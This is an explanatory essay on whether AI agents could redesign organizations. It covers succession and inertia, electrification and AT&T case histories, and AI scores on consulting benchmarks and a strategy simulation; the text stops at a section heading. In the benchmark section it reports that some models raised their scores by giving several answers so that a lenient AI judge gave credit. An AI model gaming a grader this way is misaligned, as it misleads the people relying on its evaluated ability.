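# Can AI redesign organizations, and should it be trusted to?

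## What does redesigning an organization involve, and what would AI take over?

Organizational redesign, or restructuring, is a deliberate change to who does what in an organization, who reports to whom, who may decide what, and how information moves between people. Senior managers usually lead the work, often with help from consultants, and it can take months or years. Organizations have often been slow to redesign themselves around a new technology. One explanation is that the change waits for succession, when new people take charge or new firms replace old ones. AI agents (AI models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little supervision) might remove that wait if they could do the redesigning.

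### What a structure is

In *Structure in Fives*, the management scholar Henry Mintzberg describes an organization's structure as how it divides labour into tasks and how it coordinates those tasks. He lists five ways to coordinate. Colleagues can talk to each other ("mutual adjustment"), or one person can instruct and monitor the rest ("direct supervision"). The organization can also set standards in advance for the steps of the work, its results, or the workers' training. Most organizations mix all five.

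Managers at the American insurer Mutual Benefit Life, for example, changed every part of the structure at once. *Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990) describes how the company handled applications for life insurance. Before the change, an application went through as many as 30 steps, involving 5 departments and 19 people. Afterward, a single employee, the case manager, handled it from arrival to the issue of a policy.

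| Part of the structure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who does what | Each clerk repeats one fixed task | A case manager does every task on an application |
| Who reports to whom | Clerks work under the eye of a supervisor | Case managers work largely on their own, with fewer layers of management above them |
| Who may decide what | Departments authorize each other's steps | The case manager decides, and asks a senior underwriter or a physician for advice in hard cases |
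| How information moves | The file travels from department to department | The case manager draws on shared databases and an expert system, which is software that applies specialists' rules |

In Mintzberg's terms, the old process depended on standardized steps and supervision. The redesign removed much of the need for both, because a person who does the whole job has few colleagues to coordinate with.

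The National Academies' *Enhancing Organizational Performance* (1997) uses "redesign" more broadly, to include a change of goals. In the narrower sense, an insurer that starts selling pensions has redesigned itself only if its jobs, reporting lines, decision rights or information flows also change.

### The five stages

A redesign has five stages: diagnosing the problem, proposing a structure, deciding on it, carrying it out, and reviewing the result. *Organization Design Challenges* (Worren, van Bree and Zybach, 2019) provides the best evidence on where redesigns go wrong. It reports how often 176 consultants had trouble with each of 25 tasks. The consultants had worked on an average of 15 redesigns each. They came from one large consulting firm and two professional associations, and their answers are impressions, so the percentages are better for ranking the difficulties than for measuring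 how often they occur.

Diagnosis requires an accurate picture of how work is done now. At Mutual Benefit, a typical application took 5 to 25 days, mostly spent passing information between departments. Hammer cites another insurer's estimate that staff worked on an application for 17 minutes of the 22 days it spent in process. Organization charts don't show this, so consultants have to get it from documents and from employees, who may not know or may not want to say. Among the consultants, 55% said they often or always had trouble finding out how people work together across units, compared with 21% for formal reporting lines. Some working rules also stay in use after the reason for them is gone. Hammer describes an office that sends foreign accounts to the corner desk because Mary, who spoke French, sat there 20 years earlier.

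To propose a structure, a team must also know what the available technology permits and what each option would cost. At Mutual Benefit, a management team supplied this knowledge. Its members saw that networks could bring all the data to one desk and that expert systems could help people with limited experience make sound decisions. They based the case manager's job on those two observations. Elsewhere, the common failure is choosing too quickly, and 59% of the consultants often or always struggle to stop a client from settling on a favourite model before looking at others. A team can also define the problem too narrowly. Managers at Ford first planned to cut the roughly 500 staff in North American accounts payable by about 20%. Then they saw that Mazda did this work with five people, and found that they had to change purchasing and receiving too. Where Ford installed the new process, it cut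 the head count by 75%.

Choosing a design requires someone with the right to decide and an honest account of who gains and who loses. Mutual Benefit's president had demanded a 60% improvement in productivity, which ruled out small repairs. In many organizations, the politics starts at this stage. Of the consultants, 62% frequently have difficulty getting participants to look beyond their own turf, and one described how stakeholders try to rewrite the criteria once they see which design the criteria favour. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is actual influence over what people decide. A president who signs the only plan presented has formal authority, but the team that wrote it may have most of the real authority.

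Carrying out the plan means fitting employees to the new jobs and changing whatever else depended on the old ones. Line managers know the employees, and the personnel and computing departments know many of the dependencies. Mutual Benefit's job-rating scheme had no place for a post with a lot of responsibility and no subordinates, so the company had to devise new ratings and pay rules. It was also revising career paths, training and promotion. Staff can simply wait for a reorganization to pass. One employee of an electronics manufacturer told Hammer that colleagues there did this. In McKinsey's survey of executives, *Taking organizational redesigns from plan to practice*, 47% said that their redesign hurt morale in the short term, and 28% said that morale was still worse six months or more afterwards.

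For the review, managers need measurements from before and after the change, and ideally from a similar unit that did not change. Mutual Benefit's average turnaround fell to between two and five days, and case managers could handle more than twice as many new applications as the company had handled before. These figures come from Hammer, who ran a consulting firm in this field, and they cover one process. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Case Management and the Integration of Labor* calls the same company innovative "(albeit financially troubled)", so a faster process does not guarantee a sound business. Judging whether the new structure had worked caused the most trouble of the 25 tasks in the consultants' survey, at 65%. The consultants have usually left by then, and Worren and colleagues add that whoever chose the structure may not welcome bad news about it.

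### Four degrees of delegation

An AI could do a little of this work or nearly all of it. Its share is the degree of delegation, and four degrees are enough to separate the cases that matter. At Mutual Benefit they might have looked like this:

- **The AI advises.** The management team asks why applications take three weeks. The AI reads the files that the team provides and points to the handoffs between departments. The team works out the new structure itself.
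- **The AI drafts for human approval.** The AI traces every application through the company's systems, then writes a full plan with the case manager's duties, a pay grade and a list of who moves where. Nothing happens until the president accepts the plan, and the president can amend or refuse it.
- **The AI acts within set limits.** The president lets the AI move tasks between departments and reassign up to ten clerks a month, and forbids it to dismiss anyone or touch pay. Nobody approves the individual moves.
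- **The AI sets the structure itself.** The AI abolishes the five departments, creates the case managers, appoints them, and changes the arrangement again when results disappoint. The president learns of it afterwards.

The scale is related to one in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement, which makes autonomy a choice, separate from capability. A very able agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a narrow task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, describes one by Morris and colleagues that ties the two more closely, with higher levels of autonomy arriving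 as AI becomes more general. For redesign, it is more useful to keep them separate, because a board can withhold the power to restructure from an AI that would be good at it, or grant that power to one that would not.

How much an AI takes over can also differ from stage to stage. An older engineering paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, separates acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and lets each range from fully manual to fully automatic. An insurer could likewise leave diagnosis entirely to an AI, let it draft a new structure, and leave the decision to the president.

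### Three things that "AI restructuring" can mean

Most current talk of AI and restructuring is about people reorganizing a firm so that it can use AI. McKinsey, which sells help with such questions, describes in *Rewired takes* an insurer that had to decide which parts of underwriting to give to people, which to give to AI agents, and which to eliminate. Many firms have yet to get that far, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Agentic AI Adoption Is Outpacing Corporate Redesign, MIT SMR–BCG Study Finds*. People also redesigned Mutual Benefit, to use expert systems instead of AI agents. Even the radical plan in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* was designed by people, Dorsey and Botha. They want AI at the payments company Block to carry the information that managers used to relay.

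An AI that advises on a reorganization produces a diagnosis or a proposal, which the firm may ignore. An AI that carries out a reorganization changes the firm directly, for example by rerouting applications, reassigning staff or altering who can access which records.

Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. Many firms could reorganize around AI without showing that an AI can reorganize a firm. An excellent AI report on the five departments at Mutual Benefit would not show whether the clerks would have accepted it.

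### The argument

The case for expecting AI to speed up redesign runs as follows:

1. Organizations are slow to redesign themselves around a new technology.
2. They are slow because redesign waits for succession.
3. AI can redesign an organization without waiting for succession.
4. So, once AI does the redesigning, the delay disappears.

The most relevant economic history for step 1 is how long firms took to rearrange work around electric power and computers. Tom Davidson, who studied the pace of AI progress for the funder Open Philanthropy, writes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* that restructuring business processes to allow partial automation typically takes decades.

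The fact that change is slow doesn't tell us why, so step 2 needs evidence from comparing firms that replaced their leaders with firms that kept them, and new firms with old ones. A single case can only weaken step 2. Hammer credits the changes at Ford and Mutual Benefit to top managers who wanted lower costs or better service, and mentions no change of leadership at either. If his account is complete, succession is not always necessary, though it might still be the usual route to change.

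Step 3 combines a claim about ability with a claim about permission. The evidence on ability includes tests of AI on consultants' tasks, results from operations research (the use of mathematical models to find the best plan, schedule or allocation under constraints), the experience of real companies, and experiments with AI organizations, in which several AI agents with different roles communicate and work towards a shared goal. Experiments with AI organizations are easier to run than experiments on firms but harder to generalize from, partly because an AI agent has no career to protect when its department closes. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that incentives in a company depend on things like contracts, whereas in a system of AI agents they come from a reward function that somebody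 specifies.

Permission depends on law and on what managers will tolerate, and how much is delegated to the AI matters a good deal. If the AI only advises or drafts, the same leaders still decide, and they can refuse a plan from an AI just as they would have refused it from a consultant. The redesign would then still have to wait for their successors. Step 3 therefore needs either an AI with the power to act or leaders who will accept a plan from an AI that they would reject from people.

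Step 4 follows only if succession accounts for the whole delay. Mutual Benefit had a willing president, but its managers still had to build the systems, rewrite the pay rules and train the staff. An AI that removed the wait for succession would not by itself shorten that work, so the relevant evidence is how long a redesign takes when those in charge already want it.

The argument matters for takeoff speed, which has a capability sense and an economic sense. Capability takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far greater ability. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for instance, forecasts how long it takes to get from fully automated coding to superintelligence. Economic takeoff speed is how quickly AI's effect on the economy goes from modest to very large. According to AI Impacts, Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over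 some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Slow redesign matters mainly for the economic sense, since a firm can own a very capable AI for years before it rearranges its work enough to profit from it.

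## Is human succession what holds redesign back?

According to step 2 of the argument, redesign waits for succession, which can mean either that a new leader takes over a firm or that a new firm wins an old firm's customers. A new leader inherits the old firm's buildings, staff and contracts, but a new firm does not. The two kinds of succession can therefore remove different obstacles, so evidence that young firms adapt well does not show that an old firm would adapt under a new leader.

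### Theories of succession and inertia

In *The Succession Problem*, Samo Burja, founder of the consultancy Bismarck Analysis, argues that succession involves handing over both power and skill, and that an institution goes wrong when its next leader receives only one. A successor without the skill can order changes without understanding how the parts of the organization fit together. A skilled successor who lacks power can see what needs changing but can't get it done.

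In step 2, succession is the event that finally lets an organization change, but Burja thinks it can also make an organization lose that ability, so a firm that replaces its leader may end up more rigid than before. Readers of the essay complained that it offers few worked cases. One argued that growth is the harder problem, because many organizations fail once they become too large for a leader to know and influence everyone.

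There is good evidence that it matters who the successor is. *Inside the Family Firm* (Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2007) studied Danish companies whose chief executives stepped down. Companies were more likely to pass to a relative if the departing chief's first child was a boy. Because a child's sex is nearly random, the study used it to isolate the effect of family succession, and estimated that handing the firm to a relative cut operating profit as a share of assets by at least four percentage points. An heir takes over whether or not they have the skill to run the firm. Profit is a poor measure of redesign, though, and the study did not test whether outsiders restructured more.

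The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman offer a theory in which leaders matter much less. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), they argue that customers, investors and regulators favour organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Reliability comes from routines that people repeat the same way each day, but these routines also make the organization hard to change. Competition therefore tends to preserve rigid organizations. Hannan and Freeman expect inertia to grow with age and size. They also expect that trying to change an organization's core will raise its risk of failure, at least for a time, because the organization gives up its tested routines and becomes as unreliable as a new one.

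On this theory, industries change mainly because new organizations replace old ones, and an old firm may be right to refuse a better structure if it would not survive the transition. But Hannan and Freeman call a structure inert when an organization can change it only much more slowly than its environment changes. An AI that sped up redesign would therefore reduce inertia, unless AI also made the environment change faster.

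### Factory electrification

The best-known case of slow redesign is the American factory's move from steam to electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the whole network turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, work stopped in an entire room.

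Factories began to use electric motors in about 1883, but at first owners changed only what turned the shafts. A professor who visited the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895 found motors in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. This was a reasonable first step because manufacturers knew the shaft system well and had to modify only its front end.

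The next arrangement, "group drive", gave each group of machines a short shaft and its own motor. "Unit drive" then gave every machine a separate motor and eliminated the shafts. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that firms could then build light, single-storey factories, because walls no longer had to support heavy equipment overhead. They could also place machines in the order materials needed them, and alter one department without shutting down the rest.

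The economic historian Paul David made the delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison patented the light bulb in 1880, yet two decades later electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article on David's work. The share passed 50% by 1919 and was nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

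David and Wright attribute the slow start largely to the old multi-storey factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them did not pay, even if new ones would have been better. Electricity also did not become much cheaper in real terms until after 1914–1917, as large regional power stations took over from the generators in individual plants. That shift depended partly on politics, because utilities first had to escape regulation by town governments. In the 1920s, a favourable investment climate allowed many firms to build from scratch. Changes in the labour market contributed to the productivity surge alongside the new floor plan. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and firms became choosier about whom they hired.

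Ignorance played some part in the delay. H. C. Spaulding, an engineer of the period, thought that manufacturers did not yet see electricity as a way to distribute power inside a plant. But some older plants went on turning their line shafts with electric motors until the 1960s, when the alternative was well known. A new owner in 1905 would have faced the same calculation as the old one, because the building and the price of electricity were the same. The change mostly had to wait for buildings to be replaced, and an existing firm could build a new factory under its existing managers. Neither history compares plants under new and old management, so new leaders may still have moved sooner than others.

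### Telephone switching at AT&T

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, took even longer to automate a single job. Operators connected calls by hand and at one time made up more than half of the company's workforce. Inventors had devised a mechanical switch by the end of the 1880s, but AT&T began a general conversion only in the late 1910s and closed its last manual exchange in 1978.

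James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross investigate the delay in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* and find that the operators' work was tied to nearly every other part of the business. An automatic exchange was of little use until customers had dial telephones and knew how to use them. Operators also wrote the tickets used to bill long-distance calls, so the company needed another way to record those calls. AT&T could automate only after adapting the technology and the rest of the firm to each other. Even then, the machines paid for themselves first in large cities, where connecting calls by hand had become very complicated, and spread to smaller places as costs fell.

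AT&T changed presidents many times over those decades, and none of the changes brought a quick end to manual switching. This counts against the idea that the firm was only waiting for the right person. It is weaker evidence about whether replacing firms brings change, because AT&T was close to a monopoly and few rivals could take its customers. Some independent telephone companies installed automatic exchanges well before AT&T, which fits the view that newcomers move faster, but they also ran smaller systems with fewer connected parts to change.

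### AI in American factories

AI provides a more recent test, with far more firms to compare. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two confidential Census Bureau datasets on manufacturers. One covers about 28,500 plants in 2021, and the other follows about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017, with growth figures up to 2021. The AI studied includes machine vision and software that predicts when equipment will fail. It predates the spread of chatbots, and only about 23% of plants used any of it in 2021.

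Among otherwise similar plants, those with one standard deviation more AI use had 1.3% lower productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital). This comparison can mislead, because well-run plants may be the ones that choose AI. The study therefore also used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects productivity only by shifting AI use. The factor was whether the plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to AI.

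Plants whose managers did not report a lack of expertise used 0.083 standard deviations more AI than comparable plants, and their value added was 0.064 lower in logarithms, or about 6%. Dividing −0.064 by 0.083 gives about −0.77, which means an extra standard deviation of AI use cuts labour productivity by about 54%. The estimated fall is 44% when the study also accounts for capital.

These enormous losses apply to plants that would have used little AI if their managers had seen a gap in expertise, about 3% of the sample, and not to the typical adopter. Such plants tended to be less digitized than average, so they probably had poorer data to train on. The division also magnifies any flaw in the instrument about twelvefold. If overconfident managers report no lack of expertise and also run their plants a little worse, the difference is counted as an effect of AI. McElheran and colleagues checked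 for such problems in small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, where the managers' answers did not predict AI use. The answers did not predict productivity there either, which is reassuring. The direction of the effect still deserves more confidence than its size, especially as a separate comparison of the same firms in 2012 and 2017 found a loss of only about 2%.

Growth followed the losses. For each extra standard deviation of AI use in 2017, firms added 0.8% more employment, 0.5% more revenue and 0.3% more labour productivity by 2021. Economists call this pattern, in which performance dips while a firm adjusts and then climbs, a J-curve. During the dip, plants held more half-finished goods, bought robots and shed workers, which suggests they were reorganizing production. But the growth figures cover only firms that survived, and McElheran and colleagues warn that they are probably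 somewhat too favourable. The productivity gain is also small beside the earlier 2% loss, so the average adopter may not have recovered fully by 2021.

The estimated effect of AI varied greatly with age. In the comparison of 2012 and 2017, it was positive for the youngest firms and declined with age. The coefficients imply that it turned negative at about 13 years. In the plant data, the instrumental-variable estimate is a 68% productivity loss at plants more than 25 years old, with no clear loss at younger ones.

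McElheran and colleagues calculate that roughly half of the productivity loss at old plants came from abandoning structured management practices, which young firms had fewer of to begin with. After adopting AI, the old plants were less likely to have front-line workers review performance figures, and fewer of their workers knew the production targets. These practices had helped managers learn from the people on the line.

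This is the best support for step 2 among these cases, but it supports the version about new firms. The study did not cover changes of leadership, so it can't show whether a new chief executive would have spared an old plant the loss. The plants that suffered had also adopted AI instead of waiting, so if their experience is typical, some older firms that hold back are avoiding a real loss. Large incumbents also had an advantage. By the study's estimate, plants that did not use AI were about 40% more productive per worker if other plants in the same firm used it. That figure comes from a similar instrument and needs the same caution.

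### Who may decide

A new leader may matter less than where a firm makes its decisions. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, used Office for National Statistics survey data to study AI use in British firms. Among 574 firms with several sites, those where only headquarters could decide to introduce new products were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI in 2023. The comparison adjusts for size, industry, age, region, productivity and management quality. Neither centralized hiring nor centralized investment approval was clearly related to AI use.

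Coyle and colleagues suggest that people close to the work are better at spotting where AI would be useful. They also say that the result should not be read as cause and effect. Strong competition might push a firm both to decentralize and to adopt AI, and sites in a franchise may experiment because they differ so much from one another. Using AI is also a much smaller step than reorganizing around it. If their explanation is right, though, replacing the head of a centralized firm would help only if the new head delegated some decisions.

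In the same survey, British firms that tracked more performance measures and set clearer targets in 2020 were more likely to use AI three years later. But old American plants tended to lose such practices after they adopted AI. A firm may therefore need good routines to start using AI, and then have to protect them from the reorganization that follows.

### New leaders and new firms

Studies of chief executives give step 2 some support. In *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions*, Michael Weisbach (1995) found that firms were more likely to sell a poorly performing acquisition around the time the chief executive changed. The executive who made an acquisition has a reason to keep defending it that a successor lacks. The same could be true of a reporting structure the previous chief executive designed.

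It is hard to tell how much of the restructuring that follows a succession the new leader causes. Boards often dismiss chief executives when results are bad, and bad results are a reason to restructure no matter who is in charge. A board may also decide to reorganize first and then hire someone to do it. In that case the succession is part of the redesign, and changing leaders earlier, without the board's decision to reorganize, would have achieved little.

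In *How Destructive Is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019) estimated new firms' contribution to productivity growth, using data on American businesses from 1983 to 2013. They concluded that most of the growth came from existing firms, and that firms' improvements to their own products mattered more than taking over products from competitors. These results would be surprising if old firms could hardly change at all. The estimates rely on patterns of job creation and loss, since nobody observes the innovations directly.

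The share of productivity growth that comes from replacement varies a good deal by industry. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) found that nearly all labour productivity growth in American retailing in the 1990s came from new shops displacing less productive ones. But many of the productive new shops belonged to large national chains, so new shops didn't always mean new firms. As with the factories of the 1920s, an existing firm could leave its old sites as they were and build the new arrangement somewhere else.

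### Five causes of delay

Succession is therefore one of several influences on redesign. The cases point to five causes of delay, and a new leader, a new firm and an AI's proposal would each address different ones.

| Cause of delay | New leader | New firm | AI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Helps if the leader brings the skill | Helps if the founders have the skill | Could help a great deal |
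| Vested interests | Removes the old leader's stake, but leaves those of other managers | Starts without the old departments | Can show who loses, but cannot overrule them |
| Required consent | Can reopen negotiations | Escapes some old agreements, but faces the same laws | Can draft terms, but cannot agree to them for others |
| Physical rebuilding | Has the same buildings and equipment to replace | Has nothing to scrap, but must pay to build | Can plan the work and reduce mistakes |
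| Learning by doing | Still has to take the staff through it | Must learn, but has less to unlearn | Can pass on lessons from elsewhere |

An AI proposal could address missing knowledge more directly than the other causes. An AI might have shown a mill owner what unit drive made possible, or listed everything at AT&T that depended on the operators. Lack of knowledge can also be the main obstacle when a firm's managers are willing to change but have never seen a better arrangement. Experiments that give firms free consulting test how much advice alone achieves. In the electrification and AT&T cases, however, better information would have saved only part of the time, because the old buildings and the customers' telephones would still have been there.

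Succession has its clearest advantage over advice in overcoming vested interests. A new chief executive can close a department that the previous one built, whereas an AI that recommends the closure leaves the decision with the person who built it. The AI might still weaken opposition by showing that a manager's objections are mistaken, or by finding a plan that leaves fewer people worse off.

A redesign may need consent from outside the firm as well as inside it. Utilities needed governments to change how they regulated them before they could supply cheap power across whole regions, and AT&T needed millions of customers to start dialling for themselves. A new president or a better plan could not secure that cooperation. The need for consent also sometimes protects people from a bad redesign, so the time spent obtaining it is not always wasted.

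Physical rebuilding caused much of the delay in electrification. It should matter less in offices whose work is already digital, because they can change who receives a file without altering the building. If AI speeds up redesign, the effect should appear in these offices before factories. That timing would also affect how quickly AI could raise output across the economy.

Learning by doing is harder to judge. The old American plants had AI and still lost productivity, partly because they dropped routines whose value may have been hard to see until they were gone. An AI with information on many earlier reorganizations might have warned them. It would have less information about habits peculiar to one plant, which the workers may never have written down, so the plant would still need trial and error to find them.

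## How good is AI at the work of management consultants?

An AI can supply a firm's missing knowledge only if its analysis is good enough to act on. Many firms buy that analysis from management consultants, so tests on consultants' tasks are the closest measure of whether AI could diagnose a problem and propose a new structure. These tests measure the quality of the work but don't track what happens when a client uses it, so they can't show whether a firm would gain by taking the advice.

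Analysis is also only part of the job. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 77 management consultants about how they spend their time. Core work took 43.5% of it, and meetings and messages took another 33%. The largest part of core work was quantitative analysis (17.8%), followed by presentations (15.1%) and contact with customers (10.4%). Tests of AI cover analysis much better than contact with customers.

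### Analytical tasks

Vidgen and colleagues used the survey to help design APEX-Agents, a benchmark, or standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. They built it at Mercor, a company that runs a marketplace for expert work. The benchmark's 480 tasks are divided equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

To create the tasks, teams of professionals first spent 5 to 10 days on an invented project, such as helping a wellness company plan its expansion abroad. Team members took roles such as partner and analyst, while another expert played the client. They wrote the emails, spreadsheets and slides that a real project would produce, and the resulting "world" contained 166 files on average. Experts then wrote tasks that an agent can complete only by using the files and software in that world. They estimated that a professional would need about 1.7 hours for a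 typical consulting task. Other experts tried 96 of the tasks from all three fields and worked somewhat faster than the estimates. About one in ten of those tasks had a minor fault.

Mercor's *Best AI models for management consulting agents* gives a sample task about a company called Brightpath. The agent receives a chart of market shares and data on Brightpath's customers. It must calculate three figures:

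- the revenue Brightpath would earn from small accounting firms if it reached its target share of that market
- the gap between its target and actual share among large consulting firms, in percentage points
- the revenue gap among mid-sized IT firms, to the nearest dollar

The agent has to round the gap in market share down to a whole number. If the gap is 4.8 points and the agent answers 4.8 instead of 4, it fails that part.

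Experts write a list of true-or-false criteria for each task, averaging between four and five per consulting task. A separate AI model then checks the agent's answer against each criterion. The main score, Pass@1, is the share of tasks on which an agent meets every criterion in a single attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the best consulting score in January 2026, at 22.7%. Across all three fields, it passed 40% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 11% of them all eight times.

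By September 2026, the best consulting score had reached 80.0%, which Mercor reported for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The two figures come from different versions of the test, though. In July, Mercor noticed that some models gave several answers to questions with only one right answer. The AI judge checked only whether the right answer was among them, so giving several answers raised the models' scores.

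*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mercor revised the test on 8 September. Experts audited the tasks three times, kept 80 in each field, and added missing information to the files. A new judge gives no credit for hedged answers, and the instructions warn agents about this. The 80.0% also comes from different test software, Loop, which cuts short the cycle in which an agent reasons and acts.

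Bennett and colleagues say scores rose overall because the tasks became clearer, so the increase from 22.7% to 80.0% overstates how much the models improved. Comparing models within the new test is more informative. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash passes 19.7% of the consulting tasks, and its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passes 77.5%. The penalty for hedging, which reduced some older models' scores by more than 20%, may explain part of that difference, but the newer model is far better even after allowing for it.

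The revised test also shows whether agents look for information nobody has pointed them to. Many tasks now depend on a convention that appears only in an old email or document. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its attempts. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%, although they scored much higher when they did. A consultant diagnosing a firm's problems needs the same habit, because the reason for an odd rule is often somewhere nobody would think to send them.

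Mercor has a commercial interest in how people read these results. It sells evaluations by human consultants, and on its page it advises firms to have experts review AI work before a client sees it. The advice is sensible, since the best agent fails one task in five. Mercor also claims that senior consultants still outperform AI on complex analysis, but it gives no human score to support this. Human consultants might also make mistakes such as forgetting to round 4.8 down to 4, but Vidgen and colleagues report how long their experts took on the 96 tasks, not how often they would have passed.

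### Scores on unseen tasks

Mercor has published the APEX-Agents tasks along with model answers, so developers could have trained later models on them, even by accident. A comparison on another benchmark, GDPval, suggests how much this can matter. OpenAI released GDPval in 2025, and it covers work from 44 occupations in nine economic sectors. Mercor has added its own private tasks and reports each model's score on both sets.

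| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's private tasks | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

On average, the five models score about 23 points lower on Mercor's private tasks than on the public ones. Mercor's tasks may be harder, but that would not easily explain why the models' ranking changed. Fable 5 scores lowest of the five on the public tasks and highest on the private ones, which would make sense if the other models had benefited more from seeing the public tasks or similar ones. If the consulting scores are too high by the same amount, the 80% score should be nearer 57%. This is only a rough guess, because most of GDPval covers occupations other than consulting.

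Researchers can also rule out recall by asking a model about something that hasn't happened yet. NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* describes an experiment by Aticus Peterson, Felipe Csaszar and Daniel Wilde in which AI models and experienced people forecast which new ventures would succeed. The leading models did significantly better than the people. So the models' business judgment can't all be recall, although picking a winner from a list is much easier to specify than designing an organization.

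### Running a simulated company

A consultant's analysis may take an afternoon, but a restructuring has effects for years, and some of them are hard to undo. Allen and McDonald tested decisions of this kind in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026) by having 34 AI models run a simulated battery company. Business schools use the same simulation, Back Bay Battery, to teach strategy.

The company earns about 80% of its revenue from an established type of battery and 20% from supercapacitors, a newer way to store energy. The player runs the company for eight simulated years. Each year, an AI model read the company's results and market news, returned 14 numbers that set sales forecasts, prices and research spending, and explained its strategy.

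The forecasts matter because the research budget can't exceed 3% of forecast revenue. A higher forecast allows more spending on research, but the simulation fires a manager whose sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year, or stay more than 20% below it for over three years. It also fires anyone who makes a loss three years in a row.

In about the fourth year, cheaper foreign competition starts to reduce sales of the old battery, whatever the player does. Supercapacitors need several years of research before customers want them, and then sales can grow very quickly. Players usually do best if they cut the cost of the old battery while making small, early investments in supercapacitors. Players who ignore supercapacitors can earn high profits but end up with a weaker company, while those who move too early run out of money.

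Allen and McDonald scored each run on total profit, total revenue, and supercapacitor revenue in the last year. (They left that last item out of total revenue to avoid counting it twice.) They put each measure on a scale from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best:

scaled result = (result − worst result) / (best result − worst result)

The final score is the average of the three scaled results, so it reflects a judgment that growth in the new business matters as much as profit.

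Some models already knew the simulation from their training data. When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four described it in detail. For the experiment, they rewrote the briefing and changed the names of the company, its products and its customers. None of the six could give useful advice about the renamed version.

OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest score, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the average of 249 MBA students who played the simulation for a course. Several newer and generally more capable models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored below the students. Models such as GPT-5 made good profits but invested little in supercapacitors. In one explanation, GPT-5 proposed stopping all research on the new technology because it would take too long to pay off. The simulation also fired some of these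 models early, which reduced their revenue further.

Nobody had told the models what to maximize, so a model that aimed for profit lost marks for doing roughly what many owners would want. Allen and McDonald reran the simulation with an instruction to maximize revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5 and two similar models improved slightly, but still did worse than the best older models had done without the instruction, so misunderstanding the goal was only a small part of the problem. The instruction hurt o3-mini, which spent too much on supercapacitors and was fired.

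The main scores also make the decline look more uniform than it was. In an easier mode, where the simulation never fires anyone, GPT-5.2 came first and o3-mini did noticeably worse. o3-mini had often won by pricing cautiously and keeping its job while investing little in supercapacitors.

The students are also a rough benchmark. They came from five classes between 2018 and 2025, and played at home while taking a course that covered this exact dilemma. Some in the later classes may have used AI despite instructions not to. Allen and McDonald treat the comparison with students as context and put more weight on the differences between models.

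The project's page, *BBB Benchmark*, describes the same long improvement and recent decline. These results are now old. The newest models Allen and McDonald ran, in December 2025, included GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which passed only 12% to 23% of the consulting tasks in the first version of APEX-Agents. Newer models may or may not still have the bias towards the existing business.

The bias would matter a good deal in a restructuring. A new chief executive can sometimes drop a project that a predecessor had a personal reason to defend. An AI has no career invested in the old business, yet several of these models favored it. If a firm asked one of them whether to reorganize around a new technology, it might well advise waiting, and the firm could wrongly assume the advice was neutral.

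In an older Cambridge game, OpenAI's GPT-4o also did better than people on most measures of running a simulated car company, but the virtual board tended to fire it sooner. The aim was to raise the company's market value without being fired. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, 344 people took part between February and July 2024. TechSpot reports that they included students and senior executives at a South Asian bank. The researchers' own start-up built the game, and GPT-4o is far behind current models.

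### Human and AI boards

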